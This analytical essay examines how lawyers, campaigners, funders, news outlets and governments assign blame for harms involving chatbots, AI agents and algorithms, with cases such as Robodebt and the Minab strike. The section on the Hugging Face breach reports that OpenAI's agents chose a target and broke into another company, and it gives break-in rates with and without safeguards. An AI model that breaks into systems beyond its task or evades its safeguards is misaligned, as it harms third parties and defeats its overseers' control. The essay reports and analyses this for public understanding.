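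Lawyers also hear from an unusual group of people. Meetali Jain, founder of the campaigning legal group Tech Justice Law, estimates that 250 people have contacted it since May 2024 about harms they attribute to chatbots, and that about 80% of them are men. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026) infers that chatbot addiction is especially common among men and boys. That may be true, but men may also be more likely to blame a chatbot or to contact a lawyer about one.

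### Why lawyers blame the design

American law protects technology companies from many lawsuits over speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post there. Companies can also invoke the First Amendment, as Character.AI's maker did in *Garcia*.

Lawyers therefore focus on the product's design instead. The Social Media Victims Law Center bases its lawsuits on features and algorithms that hold users' attention, not on what users post. Its founder, Matthew Bergman, spent 30 years suing asbestos companies and wants social media companies to have "a duty to design a product that isn't defective". A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), after young men died in a car travelling at over 100 miles an hour. Their parents blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the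 user's speed. The court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim because the claim did not depend on anyone's message.

Plaintiffs suing over a chatbot's words can avoid Section 230 by arguing that the company's own software generated them, but a company's own words look more like speech that the First Amendment protects. A claim about the app's design may avoid both problems. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product only so far as the claims concerned defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it.

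The legal rules therefore shape how plaintiffs' lawyers explain the cause of a harm. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law announced a lawsuit over the death of Mathias Habib, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. The accusation concerns what the chatbot said, but the alleged defects are weak safeguards and a design that maximises engagement. A chatbot that wasn't designed to maximise engagement could also discuss suffering with a 15-year-old. Mathias's father objects that OpenAI is allowed to talk to children at all, which fits the alleged facts better, since a working age limit would have prevented the conversations.

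Some firms also try to change the law. Edelson, which represents the Raines, accompanied them to a Senate hearing and takes some credit for the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would let people sue over AI systems as defective products under federal law. The firm has also provided AI training to hundreds of federal judges. The AI LEAD Act would bring the firm business, but it would also help families whose claims now depend on whether a judge considers software a product.

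### Three readings of the Hugging Face breach

Campaigners and researchers can gain donors, members and invitations to speak from a prominent disaster if it illustrates the problem they work on, though they are seldom paid to blame a company. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 illustrated several such problems.

People worried about losing control of AI focused on the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nate Soares, director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called the breach "a warning shot to not make them smarter". The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio expected more "misaligned and dangerous AI behavior" if development continued on its current path.

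Others saw corporate negligence. Nguyen and colleagues' article on "rogue" agents describes 64 days of operational failures at OpenAI and finds no evidence that anyone would have been unable to control the agents. They also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins 2026), which discusses later intrusions by OpenAI's agents, goes further and denies that AI can act independently at all. That claim is hard to reconcile with agents that chose their own target and worked out how to break in.

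Others blamed the concentration of economic power, including Sam Altman, who holds much of it himself. IT之家's *奥尔特曼谈OpenAI模型入侵Hugging Face* (2026) reports that he thought it would be frightening for one company, person or model to have more power than everyone else combined, and that he wanted AI's capabilities spread more widely. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported both requests, and OpenAI had not agreed to either at the time. Delangue wanted the computing power for his own company's community, but publishing the records would help outsiders check everyone's account.

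Other companies used the breach in a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Nvidia led dozens of companies in an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence, days after many of them had signed a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips that these models run on. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, did not sign the letter. Safety advocates drew the opposite lesson from the breach, because users can sometimes strip the safeguards from models they have downloaded.

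The first two readings are compatible as accounts of what happened, since it would not have happened without both the agents' behaviour and the managers' decisions. They conflict over what to do next. If management was the whole problem, OpenAI can keep building stronger models behind better safeguards. OpenAI's finding that its usual safeguards made a break-in more than 100 times less likely partly supports this view. But if agents broke in once in every 100 runs without safeguards and once in every 10,000 with them, a company that carried out 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic reviewed, would still expect about 14 break-ins.

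Nearly everyone drew a lesson that supported a remedy they already favoured, which is a reason for suspicion. But Soares and Bengio had warned of such behaviour for years, and a specific warning before an event deserves more weight than an interpretation afterwards.

### Who pays for AI research?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known study of company money in academic AI research. It counted the computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto who had ever received grants or awards from large technology companies.

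| Faculty | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, if known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Had published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The last column shows what the percentage would be if none, or all, of the faculty whose funding is unknown had taken company money. Faculty who had published on ethics were no more likely to have company funding than AI researchers in general, so these figures do not suggest that companies singled out ethicists. The study also did not test whether funded researchers reached conclusions more favorable to the companies, as Barnes and Bero tested for research on passive smoking.

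Abdalla and Abdalla concede that they cannot prove intent, since the tobacco industry's motives came out only through lawsuits. They also say they chose the comparison with tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. The admission is candid, but provoking that reaction is an odd aim for a paper about bias. Their best example of a double standard is that Google, while funding academics itself, questioned a watchdog's critical research because a rival, Oracle, had funded the watchdog.

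Later studies cover more research but leave the same gap. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* that 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding. Of these, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. The difference may arise because companies are buying influence, or because they supply better computers and data. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives a more direct example of hidden interests, an article on AI policy with 17 authors, five of whom had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

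Even researchers who study industry influence find it hard to be independent of industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that editors with recent company ties had handled about a third of the social media papers they could check. The four researchers disclose that two of them belong to a university centre that has taken money from Microsoft, one of the companies in their study.

Research on AI safety depends heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues that describes a close-knit safety community that relies on trust and reputation, has great influence on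 policy, and risks groupthink. A researcher who concluded that advanced AI posed little danger might well expect fewer grants. But critics make the same inference from money to bias about companies, and it needs the same evidence here, which nobody seems to have collected.

These two sources of money also overlap. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to produce new donors, and graduates of a training programme it funded now make up a meaningful share of safety staff at some of the largest AI companies.

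### Musk and Altman reverse roles

In January 2026, Elon Musk shared a post linking ChatGPT to nine deaths and added "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026). In another post, quoted by Complex, he wrote that ChatGPT had "convinced a guy to do a murder-suicide". Musk owns xAI, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, and he was suing OpenAI at the time.

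Altman replied that almost a billion people used ChatGPT and that some of them might be in "very fragile mental states", as NDTV reports. He then wrote that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Tesla's Autopilot.

Musk had taken a different view of his own chatbot. When Grok produced sexualised images of real people, he said in a statement quoted by MEXC that it generated images "only according to user requests". But ChatGPT also responds to user requests. The two cases may differ because someone who asks for an illegal image already wants it, while a chatbot might persuade a deluded man to do something he had not planned. That difference does not explain Tesla's argument in *Benavides* that the driver was solely at fault for a crash on Autopilot.

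Altman did little better. He defended ChatGPT by citing how many people use it, then gave a death count for Autopilot without saying how many people had used it or how far they had driven. He also counted any death "related to" Autopilot, while OpenAI denied causing a death in *Raine* despite months of conversations about suicide. Both men fail the role-reversal test, though each could still be right that the other's product has contributed to deaths, and a jury had already found that Autopilot had.

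AI companies and investors also use campaign money to answer their critics. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025, attracted more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes candidates who favour strict state laws on AI, and argues that a patchwork of such laws would hold back American companies and help China. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more regulation. The gift may be sincere and still serve Anthropic's interests, as may OpenAI's request for a tougher California law.

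### Do critics exaggerate the technology's power?

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, accused many critics of "criti-hype", the habit of accepting companies' sales talk and turning it into a warning. When a company boasts that its software can control what people do, the critic agrees but calls this terrifying. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his later complaint that researchers prefer fashionable new technologies to the ones already causing harm.

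The charge has been useful to companies too. LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised the essay for describing work that magnifies "imagined dangers". But exaggerated warnings can also help a company. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects Vinsel's essay with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg sells investors a "mind-control ray". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay and colleagues that investors take OpenAI's stories about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful.

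Vinsel's argument fits the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that boasted of using Facebook data to target voters by personality. Many critics repeated the boast as a warning, but in 2020 Britain's data regulator found that the firm had mostly used common methods. The argument also applies to Jain's claim, in Tech Justice Law's announcement, that OpenAI's models are "designed to manipulate users' emotions". OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o within days because it flattered users more than the company intended, which suggests the company had less control over the product than Jain alleges. Warnings about AI agents are harder to dismiss in this way now that agents have broken into real companies.

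Defenders of lawsuits and campaigns reply that companies hold the evidence and rarely release it without pressure. Tobacco companies' files and the crash recording that an expert for the victims recovered in *Benavides* support this claim. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly everything known about the Hugging Face breach comes from OpenAI's report, the review by METR and Redwood Research, Hugging Face's account, and a conference talk by OpenAI's researchers. Investigators with legal powers could also demand managers' messages.

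In the chatbot cases, however, lawsuits have so far revealed less than one would expect from this argument. The Raines' complaint relied partly on Adam's chats and OpenAI's publications, and a newspaper, not a lawsuit, revealed that OpenAI's staff had discussed calling the police about the Tumbler Ridge killer. The lawyers' duty to their clients can also keep a company's internal records secret, because a grieving family may reasonably prefer a settlement to years in court. Character.AI told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it had reached a "comprehensive settlement of all claims" with the families suing it.

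## How do the interests of news organisations shape who is blamed?

The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's debate about calling the police. Its owner, News Corp, had agreed to license its articles to OpenAI. The New York Times, which reported at length on Adam Raine's death, was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time. Both papers therefore had business interests in the company they were covering. They also had an interest in attracting readers, which probably affects far more of the coverage.

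### Novelty, victims and deadlines

National newspapers report very few suicides, but a death after months of conversation with a chatbot is new, so reporters cover it. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found a similar preference for novelty in the AI Incident Database's news reports. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018, then coverage of robots declined, and in 2023 reports about ChatGPT surged. Reporters looking for something new have reason to name the machine. An employee who skips an approval step or a firm without backups is not news, so a reporter covering the mail-order firm's loss would almost have to lead with the agent.

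Editors also want a victim whom readers can picture. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and asked them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Negative wording also attracts readers. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed about 105,000 headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its visitors, and found that each extra negative word raised the click rate by about 2.3%. Neither finding predicts which party a reporter will blame, because a bereaved mother and a falsely accused employee both make a moving story.

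Deadlines have a clearer effect on blame, because reporters working to them rely on whoever has an account ready. After a crash that is usually the police, and after a death linked to a chatbot it is often the family's lawyers. In Tempe, the police spoke long before the NTSB did. Most American states protect news outlets from defamation claims if they report court documents fairly and accurately, so repeating a complaint takes less work and carries less legal risk than investigating it. OpenAI took three months to answer the Raines' complaint, and until then the most detailed public account was the family's. When something goes wrong inside an AI company, the company usually knows most about it, and its description can become the headline, as in "OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control". Hasty coverage can therefore hurt either a driver or a developer, depending on whose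 account is available first.

### One person's story or a general trend

Researchers call a news report "episodic" if it focuses on one person or event, and "thematic" if it focuses on trends and background. *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (FrameWorks Institute, 2017), a guide to communicating about social issues, contrasts two reports on childhood obesity. The episodic one is about an eight-year-old English boy who weighed 218 pounds, and the thematic one is about a survey in which 30% of American school districts had banned junk food from vending machines. Episodic reports are more common because of the way newsrooms work, according to *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* (McLeod and colleagues, 2022), a review of framing research.

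In the 1980s the political scientist Shanto Iyengar tested whether the way television news presents a problem affects whom viewers blame for it. Viewers watched a tape of seven news stories, one of which differed between groups. For example, some people saw a report on poverty as a national problem and others saw a report on particular poor people. They then explained in their own words why poverty exists. Those who saw the national report were more likely to blame society, and those who saw individual cases were more likely to blame the poor. Iyengar also found that people's explanations affected how they rated the president (*Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs*, 1987). He later extended the research to crime, terrorism and racial inequality, among other issues (*Is Anyone Responsible?*, 1991).

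Later research is much less clear-cut. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, note that Iyengar's results went in the predicted direction but did not reach statistical significance, although Iyengar's own summary calls the influence of framing significant. In their experiment, 197 students read either an unrelated article or one in favour of abolishing Social Security, the American state pension. One man's story persuaded them more than statistics did. But only the story of a 73-year-old chief executive, and not that of a 65-year-old with memory problems, made them see retirement as more of an individual responsibility.

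The effect can reverse outside the laboratory. Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, linked a Dutch survey of 3,270 people to news coverage of the economic crisis that began in 2009. Exposure to episodic news made people blame individual citizens less. Geise and Maubach (2024), in *Catch me if you can*, gave 143 people illustrated articles about animal welfare. The episodic version led them to hold both individuals and politicians more responsible.

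The results may differ because the people in the stories differ. *The Interaction of Priming and Framing in the Mass Media* (Gross, 2007) reports that Iyengar's respondents were more likely to blame a poor person who was a single mother or not white. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) found that readers tend to support whoever a report labels the victim, but the effect was reliable only among readers who later mentioned that wording as a reason. Somebody who lost a job in an economic crisis may look more like a victim than somebody who has been poor for years.

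Framing effects are usually small and may not last, as McLeod and colleagues point out, but they can be fairly strong when people know little about a subject. Most readers probably know little about how an AI agent or a driver-assistance system works.

### The user, the chatbot or the company

A report about one poor person shows viewers only that person to blame, but a report about Adam Raine has two central characters, Adam and ChatGPT. Readers will probably blame the chatbot if the reporter mainly quotes its replies, but they may blame Adam if the reporter dwells on his earlier suicidal thoughts and the terms of use. Both versions are episodic and could leave out OpenAI's decisions about safety testing.

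Iyengar's experiments do not predict which character readers would blame, and a large review of later research may not either. Lene Aarøe, a political scientist collecting studies for such a review, required the stories in each study to describe a person and excluded stories about "non-human actors" (Aarøe's 2024 call for studies, *Meta-analysis of episodic frames*).

Thematic stories do not consistently favour one side either. Altman's defence of ChatGPT was thematic because he cited its number of users. But NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes was also thematic, and it looked worse for Tesla than a single crash in which the driver had dropped his phone.

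### Headlines in which the model acts

*AnthroScore* (2024) measures how far a sentence treats a system as a person. It hides the word for the system and uses a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". News headlines scored higher than research paper abstracts, and verbs such as "say", "beat" and "fool" were typical of high-scoring headlines. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that news articles increasingly portrayed AI as something that thinks, and almost always described a language model's text as something the model had "said" or "claimed".

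Klonick's article about the Hugging Face breach was called *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, while Fortune's headline said of OpenAI that "its agents hacked Hugging Face". Software does the hacking in both headlines, but only Fortune's tells readers whose software it was. Counts of how often AI headlines hold developers, users or institutions responsible are hard to find. Grammar alone would be a poor substitute, because "ChatGPT said" makes the model the subject of the verb without excusing OpenAI.

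Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test of whether such wording matters, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Four groups of Americans read articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in two versions with nearly the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read warnings about catastrophic risks. Before and after reading, participants saw short descriptions of accidents, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible.

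The wording made no meaningful difference to the rankings when Hou and colleagues analysed both technologies together. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the developer's rank but was inconclusive for the ranks of the user and the AI system. The analysis covered 815 people, so a large immediate effect is unlikely.

The experiment is weaker evidence about news of a particular accident. Participants read general explanations of AI and then judged unrelated accidents, whereas a newspaper reader sees the person-like wording in the report of the accident itself. Hou and colleagues included the catastrophic warnings to check that a single reading could change opinions, and the warnings did make people much more negative about AI's effect on society. But even the warnings did not clearly change whom people held responsible. It may be hard for any general article to change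 the rankings, or the rankings may be too crude to show a small change in opinion, since a party has to overtake another to change its rank.

An earlier experiment, by Ziv Epstein and colleagues in 2020, found an effect when the description concerned the event that people were judging, which was the making of a painting with AI. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) reports that people gave the AI more responsibility for the painting if the description presented the AI as a person-like agent instead of a tool. The experiment was about credit for a painting, not blame for a death, but its design is closer to how people read the news.

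### Lawsuits, licences and owners

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, seeking billions of dollars. In May 2025 it licensed its articles to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year, or about 1% of its revenue. News Corp's 2024 contract with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. Later that year two News Corp companies sued the AI search firm Perplexity. The Washington Post, which reported on the missing Tesla recording, belonged to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and owns Zoox, which competes with Tesla in robotaxis.

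The Journal's report on Tumbler Ridge damaged a company that was paying the paper's owner for a licence, which is good evidence that the licence did not control that story. The Times's reporting on Adam Raine and the Post's on Tesla fitted their owners' interests better, but transcripts supported the Times's reporting and a recovered recording supported the Post's. The Times would also gain little in court from stories about suicide, because its lawsuit is about copying. These examples cannot show how often editors drop or soften stories, because readers see only what is published.

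Chen and colleagues mention conflicts of interest as a possible influence on AI reporting but do not test for that influence. A good test would compare how one newsroom covers a company it is suing and a company that pays it, before and after each relationship began. Because the same newsroom covers both companies, its general hostility to technology or enthusiasm for it could not explain a difference. This test is possible at the Times and News Corp, which both have relationships of each kind.

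Research on other industries suggests that any effect of AI licences on news coverage may be easier to find in which accidents an outlet covers than in what it writes about them. Graham Beattie and colleagues (2021) found that American newspapers gave less coverage to car safety recalls when the carmaker was one of their more frequent advertisers, though competition from other newspapers reduced the bias. Stefano DellaVigna and Johannes Hermle (2017) found no sign that News Corp and Time Warner publications favoured films from their own companies' studios, and could rule out a bias as small as one extra star in every 13 reviews. Few readers notice a recall that their newspaper ignored, whereas critics sign their reviews and readers can compare them.

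Nearly all news outlets share one conflict of interest, so comparing them would not reveal it. Publishers depend on clicks from search results, and the Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when the page included an AI summary, and in 15% when it did not. Even a publisher with no lawsuit, licence or technology investor therefore has a reason to resent AI companies.

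### What reporters have uncovered

Large news organisations reply that they keep their business staff out of editorial decisions and tell readers about conflicts of interest. The Times usually mentions its lawsuit in articles about OpenAI, and the Journal usually mentions News Corp's licence. These rules help, but the study of car recalls suggests that the separation is imperfect, since American newspapers have long claimed to keep advertising separate from editorial decisions too.

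Their better argument is what reporters have found. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that scholars first developed the idea of "algorithmic accountability" from press investigations, and credits journalists with uncovering harms caused by discriminatory design. STAT revealed UnitedHealth's 1% target, and the Journal revealed that OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge killer's account, neither of which the companies had volunteered.

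In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a commercial tool that predicted whether defendants in Florida would commit further crimes. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were broadly correct, and mathematicians later showed that a tool generally cannot be fair by both measures when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ. Each used the measure that better supported its view of the tool, but few people would have known there was a choice of measures without ProPublica's investigation.

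Reporters can also correct the impression their own headlines give. In June 2020 the Times revealed that police in Detroit had arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a false face match. The headline was "Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm", but the article explained that detectives had included his photograph in a line-up they showed to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on surveillance video.

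## How do governments place blame, and what do they gain?

Detroit's police chief, James Craig, blamed Robert Williams's arrest on sloppy detective work. This was fair, given how the detectives had run the line-up, and it also suited the department, which wanted to keep its face recognition software. Governments can be interested parties when they buy and use AI, take AI companies to court, or write the laws on who pays for harm.

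### Why officials avoid blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size, a policy has to help more than two people for every one it hurts to win support on balance. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, look for scapegoats and pass decisions to others, even when this means giving up powers that could have earned them credit.

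*The Blame Game* (Hood, 2011) sorts the methods officials use to avoid blame into three kinds. In a presentational strategy, they present events favourably or say nothing. In an agency strategy, they arrange for somebody else, such as a contractor or an advisory board, to hold formal responsibility. In a policy strategy, they choose procedures that are hard to criticise, such as a strict protocol that leaves staff no discretion. An algorithm suits all three strategies, because a minister can describe it as objective, buy it from a vendor and point out that it treats everyone by the same rule.

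But motives are hard to prove. In a review of Hood's *The Blame Game*, Boerbaitz points out that an official who hands decisions to specialists may want to avoid blame, to make better decisions, or both. Hood accepts this, and also thinks that public arguments over blame can help establish who was responsible.

Avoiding blame can also backfire. *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2021) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more support than those who deflected it. The executives were hypothetical, however, so the experiments don't capture the risk of being sued after accepting blame. *Bespoke scapegoats* (2023), a paper on scientific advisers in the pandemic, adds that experts whom politicians blame may "bite back", and that the public may trust the experts more. Governments that blame software may still face this risk,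 because the vendor can respond even though the software cannot.

It is doubtful whether algorithms protect officials from blame. American survey experiments described a judge releasing a drunk driver who later killed someone. Respondents blamed the judge about as much for following an algorithm's advice as for deciding alone. Officials may still choose an algorithm because they expect it to protect them.

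### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover money from welfare recipients it thought it had overpaid. The software, which was not AI in the modern sense, took a person's yearly income from tax records and, if it had no more precise data, spread that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging this over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The student therefore seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, although every report to the welfare office was true.

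Under Robodebt, ministers and officials first blamed claimants, who had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's summary, notes that the scheme looked back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. In December 2016 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, warned on television that people who owed money "may end up in prison". A royal commission later criticised Tudge for using the media to discourage complaints about the scheme, according to the Goulburn Post. By then the government had agreed to repay more than A$750 million it had wrongly recovered from nearly 400,000 people. The commission's report, quoted by The New Daily (2023), called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

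The software did what officials had designed it to do, although the nickname, which came from critics, suggests a machine out of control. Earlier governments had also used averaging, but on a smaller scale and usually after staff had looked for better evidence. The new scheme saved money by dropping most of that work.

After the government conceded that the scheme was unlawful, the dispute moved to whether officials or ministers were to blame. The royal commission criticised both. It found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, took the proposal to cabinet in 2015 without the information that ministers needed. It also referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC).

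In March 2026 the NACC found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that one of the two, Mark Withnell, misled another department while it was preparing the cabinet submission. The other, Serena Wilson, misled the national ombudsman in 2017. Neither faces prosecution, because their key admissions to the investigators "are not admissible in criminal proceedings", according to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026).

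Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the result as clearing him of misleading cabinet. He also argued, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*, that ministers have to be able to rely on their departments' advice. The Labor government that replaced his, which had promised the royal commission during its election campaign, blames the ministers. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses them of having "dismissed or ignored" warnings for almost five years.

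Officials misled the people who wrote the 2015 submission, so Morrison has a reasonable defence for that year. That defence does not cover the ministers who kept the scheme going for almost three years after it drew heavy public criticism in late 2016. They could have asked whether it was legal, and a court challenge in 2019 was enough to end it. Taxpayers have met the cost, including a further A$475 million in compensation that the government agreed to pay in 2025.

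### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing mostly children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

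The American military was using Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that searches satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports for possible targets. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

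Most of what outsiders know about the causes of the strike comes from unnamed officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. They listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their account for a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. The title goes further than the evidence, since the officials gave AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon has not published a finding that AI was to blame.

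Political leaders are accountable for the staff cuts that had weakened the office responsible for protecting civilians, while an account that stressed AI would direct attention to a contractor. President Trump at first blamed Iran. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's report, says that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. If Trump had been told, this would be a clear case of private knowledge contradicting a public statement, but the report does not establish that he was.

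Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Anthropic has a particular interest in saying that a human makes the final decision, because it had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons. David Petraeus, a retired general who was not involved in the decision at Minab, also believes that a human made it.

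They may well be right, but human approval does not rule out the software as a cause. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Planners had probably checked many of the targets beforehand, so 86 seconds is not how long each one was reviewed. Still, if officers had only a few minutes to question a recommendation that analysts once spent hours preparing, they would be in Elish's moral crumple zone.

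*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that rules requiring a human to approve an algorithm's output shift responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to the operator. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its faults. Human review can catch errors, but requiring it becomes a way of avoiding blame if the agency gives reviewers too little time or information to disagree with the algorithm.

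The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the strike. It has a legitimate reason to keep targeting methods secret, but it has published such findings before. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the military released a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages within seven months.

### Governments as accusers

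On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages, which makes them closer to one accusation than to eight independent judgments. Sharing this work is not improper, and it saves public money.

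States often pay outside lawyers a share of whatever they recover, as many did when they sued tobacco companies. Iowa caps that share, in steps that fall from 25% of the first $10 million to 5% of anything above $25 million. Lawyers could receive at most $8.5 million from a $100 million recovery, far less than the third that a private client might pay. If the eight states agreed to a percentage, their lawyers have much more reason than lawyers paid by the hour to prefer a large settlement to a trial that would establish what OpenAI did.

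The states could gain a great deal of money. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that they want fines of up to $50,000 per violation. At that rate, 20,000 violations would cost OpenAI $1 billion, so the total would depend heavily on whether a court counts each misleading statement or each person who saw it. As in the case against Meta, states can usually win such claims without proving that anyone was injured, so a victory would not settle causation in *Raine*.

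The November elections may have motivated the states, which sued 20 days beforehand. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Six of the eight states (75%) were electing an attorney general in November, but so were 30 of the 43 states that elect one (70%), so attorneys general facing an election were hardly more likely to sue. The states could still have chosen the date for publicity, since a lawsuit that takes years to prepare could have been filed three weeks later.

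California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in mid-November, after the election. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public. Bonta had a different reason to act, because in 2025 he had allowed OpenAI to restructure as a more conventional business after it made promises about safety, and he could expect criticism if it broke them.

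Attorneys general also have a legal duty to enforce consumer protection law, and OpenAI had publicly admitted several of the failures the states cite. OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that apply to the whole industry. That request is fair, but faults at rival companies would not make OpenAI's own statements true.

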